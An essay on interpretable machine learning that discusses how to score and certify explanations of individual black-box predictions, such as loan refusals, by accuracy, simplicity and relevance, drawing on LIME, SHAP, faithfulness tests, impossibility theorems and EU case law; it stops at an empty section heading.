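# Scoring and Certifying Explanations of Black-Box Predictions by Accuracy, Simplicity and Relevance

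## Explaining one prediction of a black-box model

Machine learning fits a mathematical function to past examples so that it can predict the outcome of new cases. Banks use such functions to score loan applications, and doctors use them to help diagnose skin cancer. Many of the most accurate functions are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a field called "interpretable machine learning" or "explainable AI" develops methods for explaining their predictions. These methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, which raises the question of how to choose between them. In 2020 the philosophers David Watson and Luciano Floridi proposed scoring each explanation on accuracy, simplicity and relevance, and described a question-and-answer procedure for finding the best trade-offs among the three. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of philosophical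 work on the field, note that the proposal has a narrower aim than some rival frameworks because it concerns the best explanation of a single outcome.

### The black box and the refused loan

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). For a loan, x might list the applicant's income, debts and years in her current job, and f(x) might be a score, with the bank lending if the score is 0.50 or higher. A learning algorithm, not a person, sets the numbers inside f, called its parameters, using past cases.

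A model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens between them. Sometimes this is because a firm keeps its model a trade secret, but disclosure would not always help. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple connected units. Beisbart and Räz explain that these units interact in such complex ways that even scientists who know every parameter cannot easily match the activity inside the network to features they recognise in the data. By contrast, a person can trace the branches of a small decision tree by eye.

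Someone might want to understand the whole of f, or only why it gave one answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, connect these two aims to two kinds of trust: trusting a model enough to use it, and trusting a prediction enough to act on it. They also warn that what matters across the whole model may not matter near one input, and vice versa. For example, debts might sway most of a bank's decisions but make no difference to the decision about an applicant whose income is far too low.

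Suppose an applicant has an income of 28,000 and debts of 12,000. Her score is 0.35, and the bank refuses the loan. If she asks why, the answer depends on what she expected or wanted instead, the *contrast outcome*. Explaining why the bank refused her rather than lending is different from explaining why it refused her rather than passing the file to a human reviewer. Similarly, suppose a model that reads handwritten digits mistakes a 1 for a 7. The lack of closed loops in the figure explains why the model did not answer 8, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model did not answer 1.

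Her follow-up questions will mostly be *what-if questions*, about what the model would have predicted had some input been different, for example if she earned 35,000 or had no debts. To ask them, she needs variables that she can reason about. The choice of variables in which to state an explanation is its *level of abstraction*. A bank's records might list single card payments, while she thinks in terms of income and debt. For images, the choice might be between pixels and pen strokes. A bad choice can rule out a good explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no explanation in terms of the presence or absence of image patches can capture.

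### What makes an answer an explanation

The philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003 a minimal account of causal explanation that fits these questions well. On his account, a description of how some factor bears on an outcome explains that outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The general claims in the description are true, at least approximately, and so are the reported facts of the case.
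2. According to the description, setting the factor to its actual value produces the actual outcome.
3. There is some other value of the factor that would produce a different outcome, and the description gives that different outcome correctly.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that, for people with her debts, the model refuses applications with an income below 35,500 and approves the rest. The facts are right, since she earns 28,000 and the bank refused her. The rule gives a refusal at 28,000, and if f approves the same application with an income of 36,000, the rule is right about that too. If the bank instead told her that the model is very accurate, that might be true, but it wouldn't tell her how the model would decide if her application were different.

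The full formula of f meets all of Woodward's conditions, but for a large network it is useless to the applicant. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation correct in every respect would duplicate the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Beisbart and Räz see a dilemma between explanations that are too complicated and explanations that are false. They suggest requiring explanations to be true, but allowing that a person can gain some understanding from a simplified model if she knows where it is wrong. If they are right, it matters a good deal how wrong the simplified model is, and where, which is part of the case for scoring explanations instead of just accepting or rejecting them.

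### Why a fitted model is easier to explain than nature

In medicine or economics, what-if questions are hard to answer because, for example, nobody can observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug at the same time. But the explainer can submit the same application to f twice, changing only the income. Watson and Floridi attribute this advantage to a fitted model being *complete*, *precise* and *forthcoming*.

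The model is complete because nothing outside its list of inputs affects its output, so there is no hidden third factor of the kind that spoils so many studies of people. Explaining a prediction is harder when the questioner cares about something that is not on the list. If race is not an input, changing it changes no prediction, but a postcode may carry much of the same information. To say what race has to do with the refusal, an explainer must add a model of how race and postcode are related, which is a claim about society and may be wrong.

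It is precise because the same input always gives the same output. Models that predict by random sampling are a fairly mild exception, since their outputs vary slightly from run to run, but less so as the number of samples grows.

A black-box model also returns an output for any well-formed input, usually quickly and at almost no cost, but there are serious exceptions. Investigators could not freely query COMPAS, a proprietary model that courts in several US states have used to predict reoffending, so they had to reconstruct its behaviour from records of its past scores. Later studies of the same records disagreed about how far it relied on race. Even when a model can be queried freely, it is not practical to test every input. With 50 yes-or-no inputs there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible cases, which would take some 36 years to run at a million queries a second, so the explainer has to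 choose which cases to test.

### What the common methods return

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes treating any explanation of a prediction as a model, the *explanation model* g, which approximates the black-box model f and is simple enough to interpret. Explanation methods differ in the kind of g they produce.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, returns a short list of features with weights. It makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs f on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original and limits the number of features in the model. In their medical illustration, sneezing and headache count in favour of a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

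SHAP, which is Lundberg and Lee's own method, returns one number per feature, and the numbers add up exactly from the model's average prediction to the prediction in question. A toy version of the loan model shows the arithmetic. Let the score be

0.60 + 0.02 × (income − 38) − 0.01 × (debts − 7),

with income and debts in thousands, where 38 and 7 are the averages among applicants and 0.60 is the average score. The applicant's income contributes 0.02 × (28 − 38) = −0.20 and her debts contribute −0.01 × (12 − 7) = −0.05, which takes the score from 0.60 down to 0.35. Real models are rarely so tidy. When features interact, the contribution of each depends on the order in which one brings them in, and SHAP averages over all the orders. It also builds in a contrast of its own, the average prediction, whether or not that is the contrast the applicant had in mind.

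A rule list returns a chain of if-then statements. A related method, Anchors, returns a single rule whose conditions are nearly always enough to keep the prediction unchanged. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives an example in which four words together lead a text classifier to a positive verdict. The rule has a precision of 0.97, meaning the verdict stays positive in 97% of sampled texts that contain all four words, and a coverage of 0.12, meaning about 12% of texts contain them.

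*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes counterfactual explanations, which give a small change to the input that would have altered the outcome. In the toy model, an income of 35,500 would have brought the applicant to exactly 0.50. Clearing all her debts would not have been enough, because it would have brought her only to 0.47. Wachter and colleagues intend these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future.

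Each of these outputs meets Woodward's conditions only partially, in a different way. An anchor by itself gives a region where the prediction stays the same, but no input at which it would change. A counterfactual gives one such input, but doesn't show which of the applicant's other details mattered. A list of weights provides both kinds of information where f is nearly linear, but where f bends sharply, a linear g can be badly wrong a short distance from the input being explained.

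### Audit, validation and discovery

Which of these a person should want depends on why she is asking. In an *audit*, she wants to know whether the model treats people fairly or lawfully. Regulators do this, and so, on a smaller scale, does the refused applicant who suspects discrimination.

In *validation*, she wants to know whether the model works for the right reasons. The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The two recognized horses in test images about equally well, with average precision of 80.45% for an older type of classifier and 81.60% for a neural network. The researchers then computed heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the classifier's output. The network's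 heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted a copyright watermark in the bottom left corner of some pictures.

About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a mark. When the researchers edited it out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier found one. The classifier had nevertheless passed its test. The test photographs came from the same collection and had the same marks, so the test score gave no warning, and the researchers say the flaw went unnoticed for almost a decade. This is more troubling than the version in some retellings, where every horse picture has the watermark and the classifier fails its test. A further analysis showed that the classifier also relied on hurdles and other features of horse shows, so an explanation of one horse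 picture would not have applied to all the others.

In *discovery*, we use the model to learn about the world. If a network classifies skin lesions well, it may have picked up something about melanoma that doctors would like to know. This moves the question from the model level (what f computes) to the system level (the part of the world that f predicts), and that step needs its own justification. Beisbart and Räz report an argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan that the main obstacle is often a lack of evidence connecting the network to the disease, rather than the network's opacity. In the watermark example, an accurate explanation of the classifier teaches us about a collection of photographs but not about horses.

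### The questioner and the explainer

Watson and Floridi's procedure has two players. Alice, the questioner, wants to understand one prediction. She brings a contrast outcome, a level of abstraction, and a decision that depends on the answer, such as whether to sue the bank. Bob, the explainer, cooperates with her and can query the black box f as often as he likes. He builds an explanation model g, and she asks what-if questions of it until she feels able to answer such questions herself. By then she has learned a third model, h. The test of h is whether she can predict what g would output for inputs she has not yet asked about.

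The three scores follow from this chain, and lower is better for each. Error measures how far g departs from f, complexity how far h departs from g, and irrelevance how little the explanation helps with Alice's decision. Alice never deals with f directly, so an explanation can fail her either because Bob's model is wrong about f or because she has misunderstood it.

### Three senses of "certify"

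Once explanations have scores, it is natural to ask whether anyone can certify one, and the word covers at least three different things.

The weakest condition is that none of the explanation's three scores, for error, complexity and irrelevance, exceeds a limit that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. An explanation that meets this condition is called satisfactory. Whether an explanation passes depends on where they set the limits and also on Alice, because another questioner might find the same g harder to follow or less useful.

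A statistical guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it bounds the chance of being wrong about f. An early paper on anchors, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), estimates a rule's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy the rule and counting how often f gives the same prediction. Since a sample may be unrepresentative, the guarantee needs both a precision threshold and a confidence level. *MAnchors* (2025) requires the precision to reach a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, one can be 95% confident that the rule holds for at least 95% of the inputs it covers, provided that those inputs occur in the same proportions as in the sampling. The rule may fail for the remaining 5%, and the guarantee does not identify which inputs those are.

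A logical proof shows that holding certain features fixed guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set of features is called a *sufficient reason*. The proof usually involves working through the inner structure of f, not just its answers. In the toy loan model, the rule "income below 30,000 means refusal" would very likely pass a 95% statistical test, but it is false for an applicant who earns 29,900 and has no debts, whose score is 0.508. An income of exactly 28,000, however, is a sufficient reason for refusal, because debts cannot fall below zero and so the score cannot rise above 0.47. This proof takes only one line of algebra because the formula is known and short.

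## Accuracy as agreement with the model

Error measures how far the explanation model g departs from the black-box model f around the input that Alice asked about. Bob can compute it without her. He takes a number of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, runs both models on each, and averages the discrepancies, giving more weight to inputs that are closer to hers:

error(g) = [w₁·L(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + … + wₙ·L(g(xₙ), f(xₙ))] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

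The loss function L turns each discrepancy into a penalty. For numerical predictions a common choice is the squared difference, and for yes-or-no predictions Bob can count disagreements. The weights w come from a function of distance called a kernel. Watson and Floridi call g *ε₁-accurate* if its error is no more than ε₁, the limit Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. If Bob drops the kernel, he scores g as an explanation of the whole of f, with no special attention to Alice's case.

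The true outcome does not appear in the formula. If f reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, an accurate g must also return 7 for that image, and a g that correctly returned 1 would be a worse explanation of f. An explanation of the horse classifier that cites the copyright watermark is also accurate, even though the watermark is a poor basis for recognising horses. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that when an explanation looks wrong, a person cannot confidently tell whether the explanation method failed or the model is flawed. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods for giving weight to features that have no statistical association with the outcome, but if f uses such a feature, an explanation of f, rather than of the world, has to include it.

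### The choice of neighbourhood

Suppose f(x) = x² and Alice asks about x = 1. Bob offers the tangent line, g(x) = 2x − 1. The gap between f and g is (x − 1)², which is 0 at x = 1, 0.01 at x = 1.1 and 1 at x = 2.

If Bob weights all inputs within a distance r of 1 equally and ignores the rest, the average gap is r²/3, which is about 0.003 for r = 0.1 and about 0.33 for r = 1. If the limit ε₁ is 0.05, the same explanation of the same prediction passes in the first neighbourhood and fails in the second. It passes only up to r ≈ 0.39. An accuracy score therefore means little unless the neighbourhood is stated, and the right neighbourhood depends on which what-if questions Alice will ask. An applicant wondering about a slightly higher income needs a smaller neighbourhood than an applicant considering a career change.

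Because the score is an average, g can also score well while being wrong at the input Alice asked about. Over the range from 0 to 2, the line 2x − 2/3 has an average squared error of 0.089, compared with 0.2 for the tangent. But at x = 1 the line returns 1.33, while f returns 1. Bob would lower his error by misreporting the prediction he is supposed to explain, which breaks Woodward's second condition. It seems sensible to require g(x) = f(x) at the explained input as a separate condition.

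Besides being close, the test inputs should separate features that tend to occur together. If two features always occur together in a sample, however large, it cannot show which of them f uses. Suppose someone explained the horse classifier as looking for the outline of a horse. On pictures that contain both a horse and a watermark, this explanation would agree with the classifier whenever the classifier found a horse, so its error would be low. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed their edited pictures to tell whether the classifier used the outline or the watermark.

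### Other tests of faithfulness

Researchers have proposed many other tests. Dembinsky and colleagues identified 362 publications on measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, only some of which concern accuracy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight tests of how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour at a given input. These tests are for explanations that assign weights to features or pick out a few as important.

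One of these, *infidelity*, is close to Bob's score. It changes the input x by subtracting some perturbation I, uses the weights φ to predict the resulting change in f, and averages the squared mistakes:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

If g is the linear model with weights φ that matches f at x, this is exactly Bob's error with a squared loss, with the choice of perturbations taking the place of the kernel. The result therefore still depends on the choice of neighbourhood. In the x² example, the slope at x = 1 gives a weight of 2, while SHAP with a baseline of x = 0 gives a weight of 1, because f(1) − f(0) = 1. For a small step up to 1.1, the squared errors are 0.0001 for the slope and 0.0121 for SHAP, but for a step down to 0 they are 1 and 0, so SHAP is more accurate there.

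Other tests work by deletion. The tester removes the features named in the explanation, usually by blanking them out or replacing them with neutral values, and measures how far the model's score falls. If she removes them all at once, the fall is called *comprehensiveness*, and a bigger fall is better. She can also remove features one at a time, starting with the most important. In an insertion test, she starts from a blank input and restores the features in order of importance. The faster the score recovers, the better the explanation. The simplest insertion test is *sufficiency*, in which she keeps only the named features and measures how much of the score is lost, so lower is better.

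Deletion and insertion can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with high debts and a low income, and also anyone with a short time in her job and a missed payment. An applicant has all four problems. Consider two explanations that each name two of them:

| Reasons named | Keep only these two | Remove only these two |
|---|---|---|
| High debts, low income | Still refused | Still refused |
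| High debts, missed payment | Approved | Approved |

Both tests score the explanations correctly. The first explanation gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because the two problems it lists would get anyone refused, but the worst possible score on comprehensiveness. The second gets the worst possible score on sufficiency but a perfect score on comprehensiveness, because this applicant could get the loan by fixing the two problems it lists.

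Testing explanation methods on models whose workings are already known can expose some errors. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this for feature attribution methods, which give each feature a weight, with a benchmark modelled on the unit tests that programmers use to check small pieces of software. It catches methods that give weight to a feature the model ignores, for example. But such tests can't settle disputes like the one in the loan example. We know that model completely, and we still can't say which pair of reasons is correct until we know what someone means by "the reasons".

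### Whether the tests agree

*DocXEval* (2026) measured how far the tests agree for models that interpret documents using more than one kind of input, such as text and images. It ranked a set of explanation methods by each test, then compared each pair of rankings across all its datasets, models and settings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The sensitivity-n test, which checks whether the summed weights of n features track the change in output when those features are removed, had correlations of around 0.5 to 0.65 with other faithfulness tests. Infidelity did not correlate with any of them, and neither did monotonicity, which checks whether the output rises steadily as features are restored.

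These zeros may simply reflect noise. In the same study, infidelity and monotonicity also failed to separate the explanation methods statistically, and a ranking that is mostly noise won't correlate with anything. The moderate correlations are perhaps more informative, since they suggest that the more reliable tests partly agree but can't replace one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Tomsett and colleagues had earlier found worse disagreement, with the method that came first on one test often coming last on another. The paper recommends using several tests and reporting where they disagree.

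Shanklin and colleagues go further and argue that most of the disagreement would remain even if the tests had no noise. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They think this happens because an explanation can be read in more than one way. A list of reasons might mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it, and each test checks one reading. If this is right, averaging several tests makes little sense, and one should choose the test that fits the use.

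Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse, stating the "principal reasons". The official guidance requires these reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to choose them. The method divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, averaging over all orders of the factors as SHAP does. It then names the factors with the largest shares. In the example above, each of the four problems gets an equal share by symmetry, so the method gives no reason to name one pair rather than another. Shanklin and colleagues note that the law aims both to discourage discrimination, by making lenders state the basis of their decisions, and to show applicants where they fell short. The second aim would be a reason to name the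 pair that the applicant in the example could fix.

### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Mathematics also limits what anyone can learn from some kinds of weights. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove such a limit for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its weights add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. It is *linear* if the weights it gives for the sum of two models are the sums of the weights it gives for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the slopes of f along a path from a baseline input to the explained one. The theorem also assumes that f comes from a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

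Suppose someone uses the weights to decide between two hypotheses about f near x, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in the worst case they can do no better than guessing at random.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. The models f(x) = x² and k(x) = 4x − 3x² both return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method must give the feature a weight of 1 in both cases. But if x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.21 while k falls to 0.77. Someone who sees only the weight cannot tell which model it describes. The argument for many features similarly involves changing the model far from x to get the desired weights, while keeping its behaviour near x the same.

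A worst-case theorem does not show that attributions usually mislead, and real models might be better behaved than k. Some things also escape the theorem altogether. If f is itself linear, its slope is the same everywhere, and the weights do reveal it. The gradient, which is the slope of f at x, correctly predicts the effect of very small changes. And anyone who can query the model can simply try the change she is interested in. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once the question is precise, repeated queries answer it reliably, and can outperform much more elaborate methods. This is a point in favour of Watson and Floridi's score, because computing it consists of such queries. If Bob read the weight of 1 as a slope and offered g(x) = x as an explanation of k, his error would show a gap of 0.33 at x = 1.1. (How many queries he needs before he can trust the measured error is a statistical question.)

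A second impossibility is that no attribution method can always point to a successful change and also give similar weights to similar people. Suppose a model approves values of x below 10 or above 20 and refuses everything in between, and that applicants can change x by at most 6. An applicant at 13 can succeed only by decreasing x, and an applicant at 17 only by increasing it, so a helpful attribution must be negative at 13 and positive at 17. If the attribution also changes gradually with x, it must pass through zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point gets no direction, even though a change within her reach would get her approved.

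### The charge of rationalisation

Even when g agrees closely with f, some critics doubt that it explains anything. A person who acts on impulse may later give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with what she did. Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that after-the-fact explanations of black-box models are like this, and called what they provide "ersatz understanding". The philosopher Will Fleisher, who defends such explanations, reconstructs the objection as follows:

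1. The explanation model computes a different function from the black-box model.
2. It also gets some of the black-box model's outputs wrong.
3. A model that differs in both these ways probably doesn't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists use idealised models all the time. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, so it is less accurate than the van der Waals equation, which allows for interactions. But a student who learns the ideal gas law still understands something about why a heated gas expands. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction, since this lets them isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours. He thinks LIME's linear models are idealised in a similar way. They are simple enough to follow, they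 set the weights of unimportant features to zero, and they pick out the pattern that matters to the person asking.

The comparison holds only in part. Physicists know fairly well under what conditions the gas law breaks down, but Bob has no such knowledge of a linear model fitted around one loan application unless he measures its error over a stated neighbourhood. Anyone competent to use the gas law also knows that it leaves out interactions as a deliberate simplification, whereas an applicant who sees a zero next to "years in current job" may not know whether the feature made no difference or whether LIME left it out to keep the list short. Fleisher claims only that such models can provide real understanding, and he requires them to be highly faithful near the input. That seems right, but it means his reply defends particular explanations that pass a test of accuracy, not the methods in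 general.

People have learned true things about models from LIME. In one well-known case, it showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. One can test this explanation without relying on the linear model by putting snow behind a husky and seeing what the classifier does, and a rationalisation would fail such a test.

Part of the dispute is about the word "explanation". Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that making a network more complex does not make its outputs less explainable, only harder to understand. On their account, the full computation already explains the output, and an interpretation converts that explanation, exactly or approximately, into one that people can understand better. LIME's linear model would then be an approximate interpretation rather than a fake explanation, but the approximation may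 or may not be good enough for Alice's purposes.

### Using an interpretable model instead

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions we should avoid the approximation by using models that people can understand, such as small decision trees. Bob could then offer f itself as the explanation, and the error would be zero in every neighbourhood.

Rudin thinks the evidence that simpler models generally predict less well is anecdotal at best, and that firms have an interest in keeping their models secret. Her more technical argument uses the *Rashomon set*, which is the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one on a given task, say within 5%. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001, and its name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large, Rudin expects it to include at least one model that people can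 interpret.

Watson and Floridi make two replies. The first is that nothing guarantees this. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem that, roughly, no learning method is best for every problem. But as they acknowledge, the theorem applies equally to black boxes. It rules out a universal guarantee for simple models, but doesn't show whether one would be good enough for loans. The second reply is that firms would keep simple models secret too, so outside auditors would still face a black box. This is a good reason to keep developing methods of explanation for auditors, but it doesn't apply to a hospital choosing its own model or a regulator that can demand disclosure.

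Whether a simple model can match a complex one seems to depend on the task. Fleisher accepts that interpretable models have comparable accuracy in many uses, but reports that many developers see a significant advantage for deep networks in visual recognition, translation and game playing. Lending is a plausible candidate for simple models because, as Shanklin and colleagues note, lenders have long used scorecards and have only recently moved to more complex models. A bank can test this by training both kinds of model on its own records and comparing their accuracy on cases not used in training.

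Even if the two models were each right about 90% of applicants, they could disagree about as many as 20%, because they might be wrong about different people. They could also rely on different features, as the two horse classifiers did despite nearly equal test scores. So a simple model from the Rashomon set does not explain why the complex one refused Alice. It could explain her refusal only if the bank had used it to make the decision and she could follow it.

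## Simplicity as the questioner's ability to follow

Bob can always get an error of zero by giving Alice the complete formula of f. Watson and Floridi imagine him doing this for a network that has correctly labelled a photograph as a cat. The network has about a hundred layers with a million parameters each. Bob's explanation meets Woodward's three conditions, since the formula is true, returns "cat" for the photograph, and returns "dog" if someone replaces the cat with a dog. But if Alice did one multiplication a second without stopping, she would need more than three years to do the hundred million multiplications for this one photograph.

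She could run the formula on a computer, but she would understand the labels it gave to new pictures no better than she understood the first one. Watson and Floridi compare her to the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment from 1980. He follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and so produces sensible replies in a language he doesn't understand.

### Whether a formula counts as an explanation in law

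EU law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, but an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how it had reached her score.

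A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that finding, appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data the agency had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value CK had been given for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

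The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It also held that a company cannot avoid explaining a calculation on the ground that it is complex. It suggested that telling CK how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, which amounts to answering her what-if questions.

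The formula is still useful for checking whether the explanation is true. In CK's case there was reason to doubt it, because the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, while the actual profiling had led to a refusal. The Court requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", so an explanation that is easy to follow but false would not be enough either. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official could therefore examine the formula while CK received an explanation she could follow.

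### Testing whether Alice can follow

Watson and Floridi measure complexity by Alice's mistakes. After she has finished questioning Bob, he chooses inputs x₁, …, xₙ that she has not asked about, and she predicts what g would output for each. Her predictions are h(x₁), …, h(xₙ), and the score is their average error:

complexity(g) = [L(h(x₁), g(x₁)) + … + L(h(xₙ), g(xₙ))] / n

L is a loss function, as in the error score. The explanation is *ε₂-simple* if its complexity is at most the agreed limit ε₂. For yes-or-no predictions, the score can be the proportion that Alice gets wrong.

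Suppose Bob's rule is that the bank refuses anyone with an income below 35,500. Alice will probably get all 20 test cases right, so the complexity would be 0. Now suppose the rule is that the bank refuses anyone whose income is below 30,000 plus half their debts, plus 1,000 for each year they fall short of five years in their job. If Alice gets 3 of the 20 wrong, the complexity is 0.15.

Alice can get a low complexity score without understanding the explanation. If g refuses 18 of the 20 test applicants, she scores 0.10 by answering "refused" every time. Bob can avoid this by choosing a test set with equal numbers of refusals and approvals, or by also testing her before she hears the explanation and measuring how much she improves.

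The score also depends on what Alice may use during the test. If she has a computer, she can predict every output of the complete formula, so the formula's complexity and error are both 0. Watson and Floridi clearly don't intend this, since they object that the formula makes her consult the program. But they also allow Alice to be a team of people and machines, in reply to the objection that they demand too much of her. These two positions are consistent only if the test limits her time or her tools, and a different limit may give a different score.

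### Counting features and parameters

Most explanation methods measure simplicity without involving a reader. LIME limits the number of features in its list. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed counting a theory's free parameters, the numbers one can adjust to fit the data. Statistical learning theory uses the *VC dimension* of a family of rules, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "refuse anyone with an income below t", the VC dimension is 1, because no choice of t refuses the richer of two applicants while approving the poorer. For rules of the form "approve anyone with an income between s and t", it is 2.

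These measures can give conflicting results. The rules "refuse if sin(ωx) is negative" have only one parameter, ω, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can fit any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points. The measures can also conflict with what people find easy. The rule "refuse anyone with at least one of these six problems" is quick to apply. Most people would probably make more mistakes with "refuse anyone with an odd number of these three problems", even though it uses half as many features.

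Watson and Floridi's main objection is that such measures ignore the choice of variables. A rule about pixels can have as few parameters as a rule about pen strokes and still mean nothing to Alice. "Refuse if debts exceed 40% of income" has one parameter, but an accountant will find it easier to follow than an applicant who is not used to percentages. They conclude that Bob should count an explanation as simple only to the extent that Alice can follow it. He might still limit the number of features when he builds g, hoping to help her, but he needs the test to find out whether it did.

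### Measuring simplicity by the shortest program

Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses a definition of simplicity that leaves out Alice but doesn't depend on how the explanation is written. It measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(g), the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes a function g. A network with a hundred million parameters that only approves incomes of 35,500 or more has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program does the same thing.

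The length of a function's shortest program depends on the programming language, but by a standard theorem, the lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant c that is the same for every function. Rao notes that this constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions. But explanations are supposed to be short, and for a short explanation c may be larger than the length being measured.

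Rao counts a function g as interpretable at level k if K(g), the length of its shortest program, is at most k. Rao proves that if k is less than K(f), every explanation at that level has some error. An explanation that agrees with f on every input is the same function as f, so its shortest program also has length K(f), which is more than k. This makes precise Rudin's remark that a fully correct explanation would duplicate the model.

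The result assumes that every possible input counts towards the error. The error can be the largest gap between f and g on any input, or an average that gives every input at least some weight. In either case, the theorem shows only that the error is above zero, and that error could come from a single input that nobody will ever submit.

A simple explanation can be exactly right if it only has to hold for inputs like Alice's. Suppose a bank's model uses elaborate rules for self-employed applicants but a single income threshold for everyone else. One line can then give an employed applicant a complete and correct explanation. Rao also concludes that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones.

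Rao also argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error together, and that some regulatory proposals implicitly require all three. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment doesn't seem to do so, because it concerns explaining one person's result, and a statement such as "with an income of 35,500 you would have been approved" can be both short and exactly true.

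A bigger difficulty is that short programs are not always easy to follow. Rao treats a function's Kolmogorov complexity as corresponding to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand it. But suppose a bank approved an applicant whenever the digit of π at the position given by her file number was even. A short program can compute this rule, but an applicant with file number 48,213 could not apply it in her head. Conversely, the rule "the output is 'cat' if the picture shows a cat" would need a very long program, yet almost anyone could predict its output. So the theorem is a sound result about how f relates to g, but it does not establish how well Alice will do on Bob's test.

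### From following g to predicting f

Watson and Floridi describe Bob's goal as getting Alice to the point where she can predict f itself, at least near her own input. Neither error nor complexity measures this directly, but together they limit how badly she can do. If h and f give different answers for some input, then either h differs from g there or g differs from f, because otherwise all three would agree. Over any fixed set of inputs, therefore,

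rate of h ≠ f ≤ (rate of h ≠ g) + (rate of g ≠ f).

Suppose Alice mispredicts g for 10 applicants out of 100, and g is wrong about f for 5. If these are 15 different people, she is wrong about f for all 15. If some applicants are in both groups, the two mistakes cancel for them, because there are only two possible answers. For example, if g wrongly refuses an applicant and Alice wrongly predicts that g approves, she is right about f by luck. If all 5 of g's mistakes fall among her 10, she is wrong about f for only 5 people. So her error rate for f is between 5% and 15%.

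The two rates must come from the same inputs with the same weights. Bob usually measures error near Alice's own case, but he might test her on applicants of every kind. If a tenth of those applicants resemble her, she could have a complexity of only 0.10 on the test while being wrong about g for all of them, and those are the cases that matter to her.

For numerical predictions, the inequality also holds for average absolute differences, but it fails for average squared differences. If g is always 1 higher than f and Alice always guesses 1 higher than g, each of these squared errors is 1, but her squared error about f is 4.

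The inequality also shows why low complexity alone is of little use. Suppose Bob tells Alice that the bank refuses everyone born on an odd day of the month. She can follow this rule perfectly, so its complexity is 0, and she predicts f exactly as badly as the rule does. The test would not reveal this, because the complexity score doesn't depend on f, and full marks might even make her more confident.

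### Language models' explanations of their own answers

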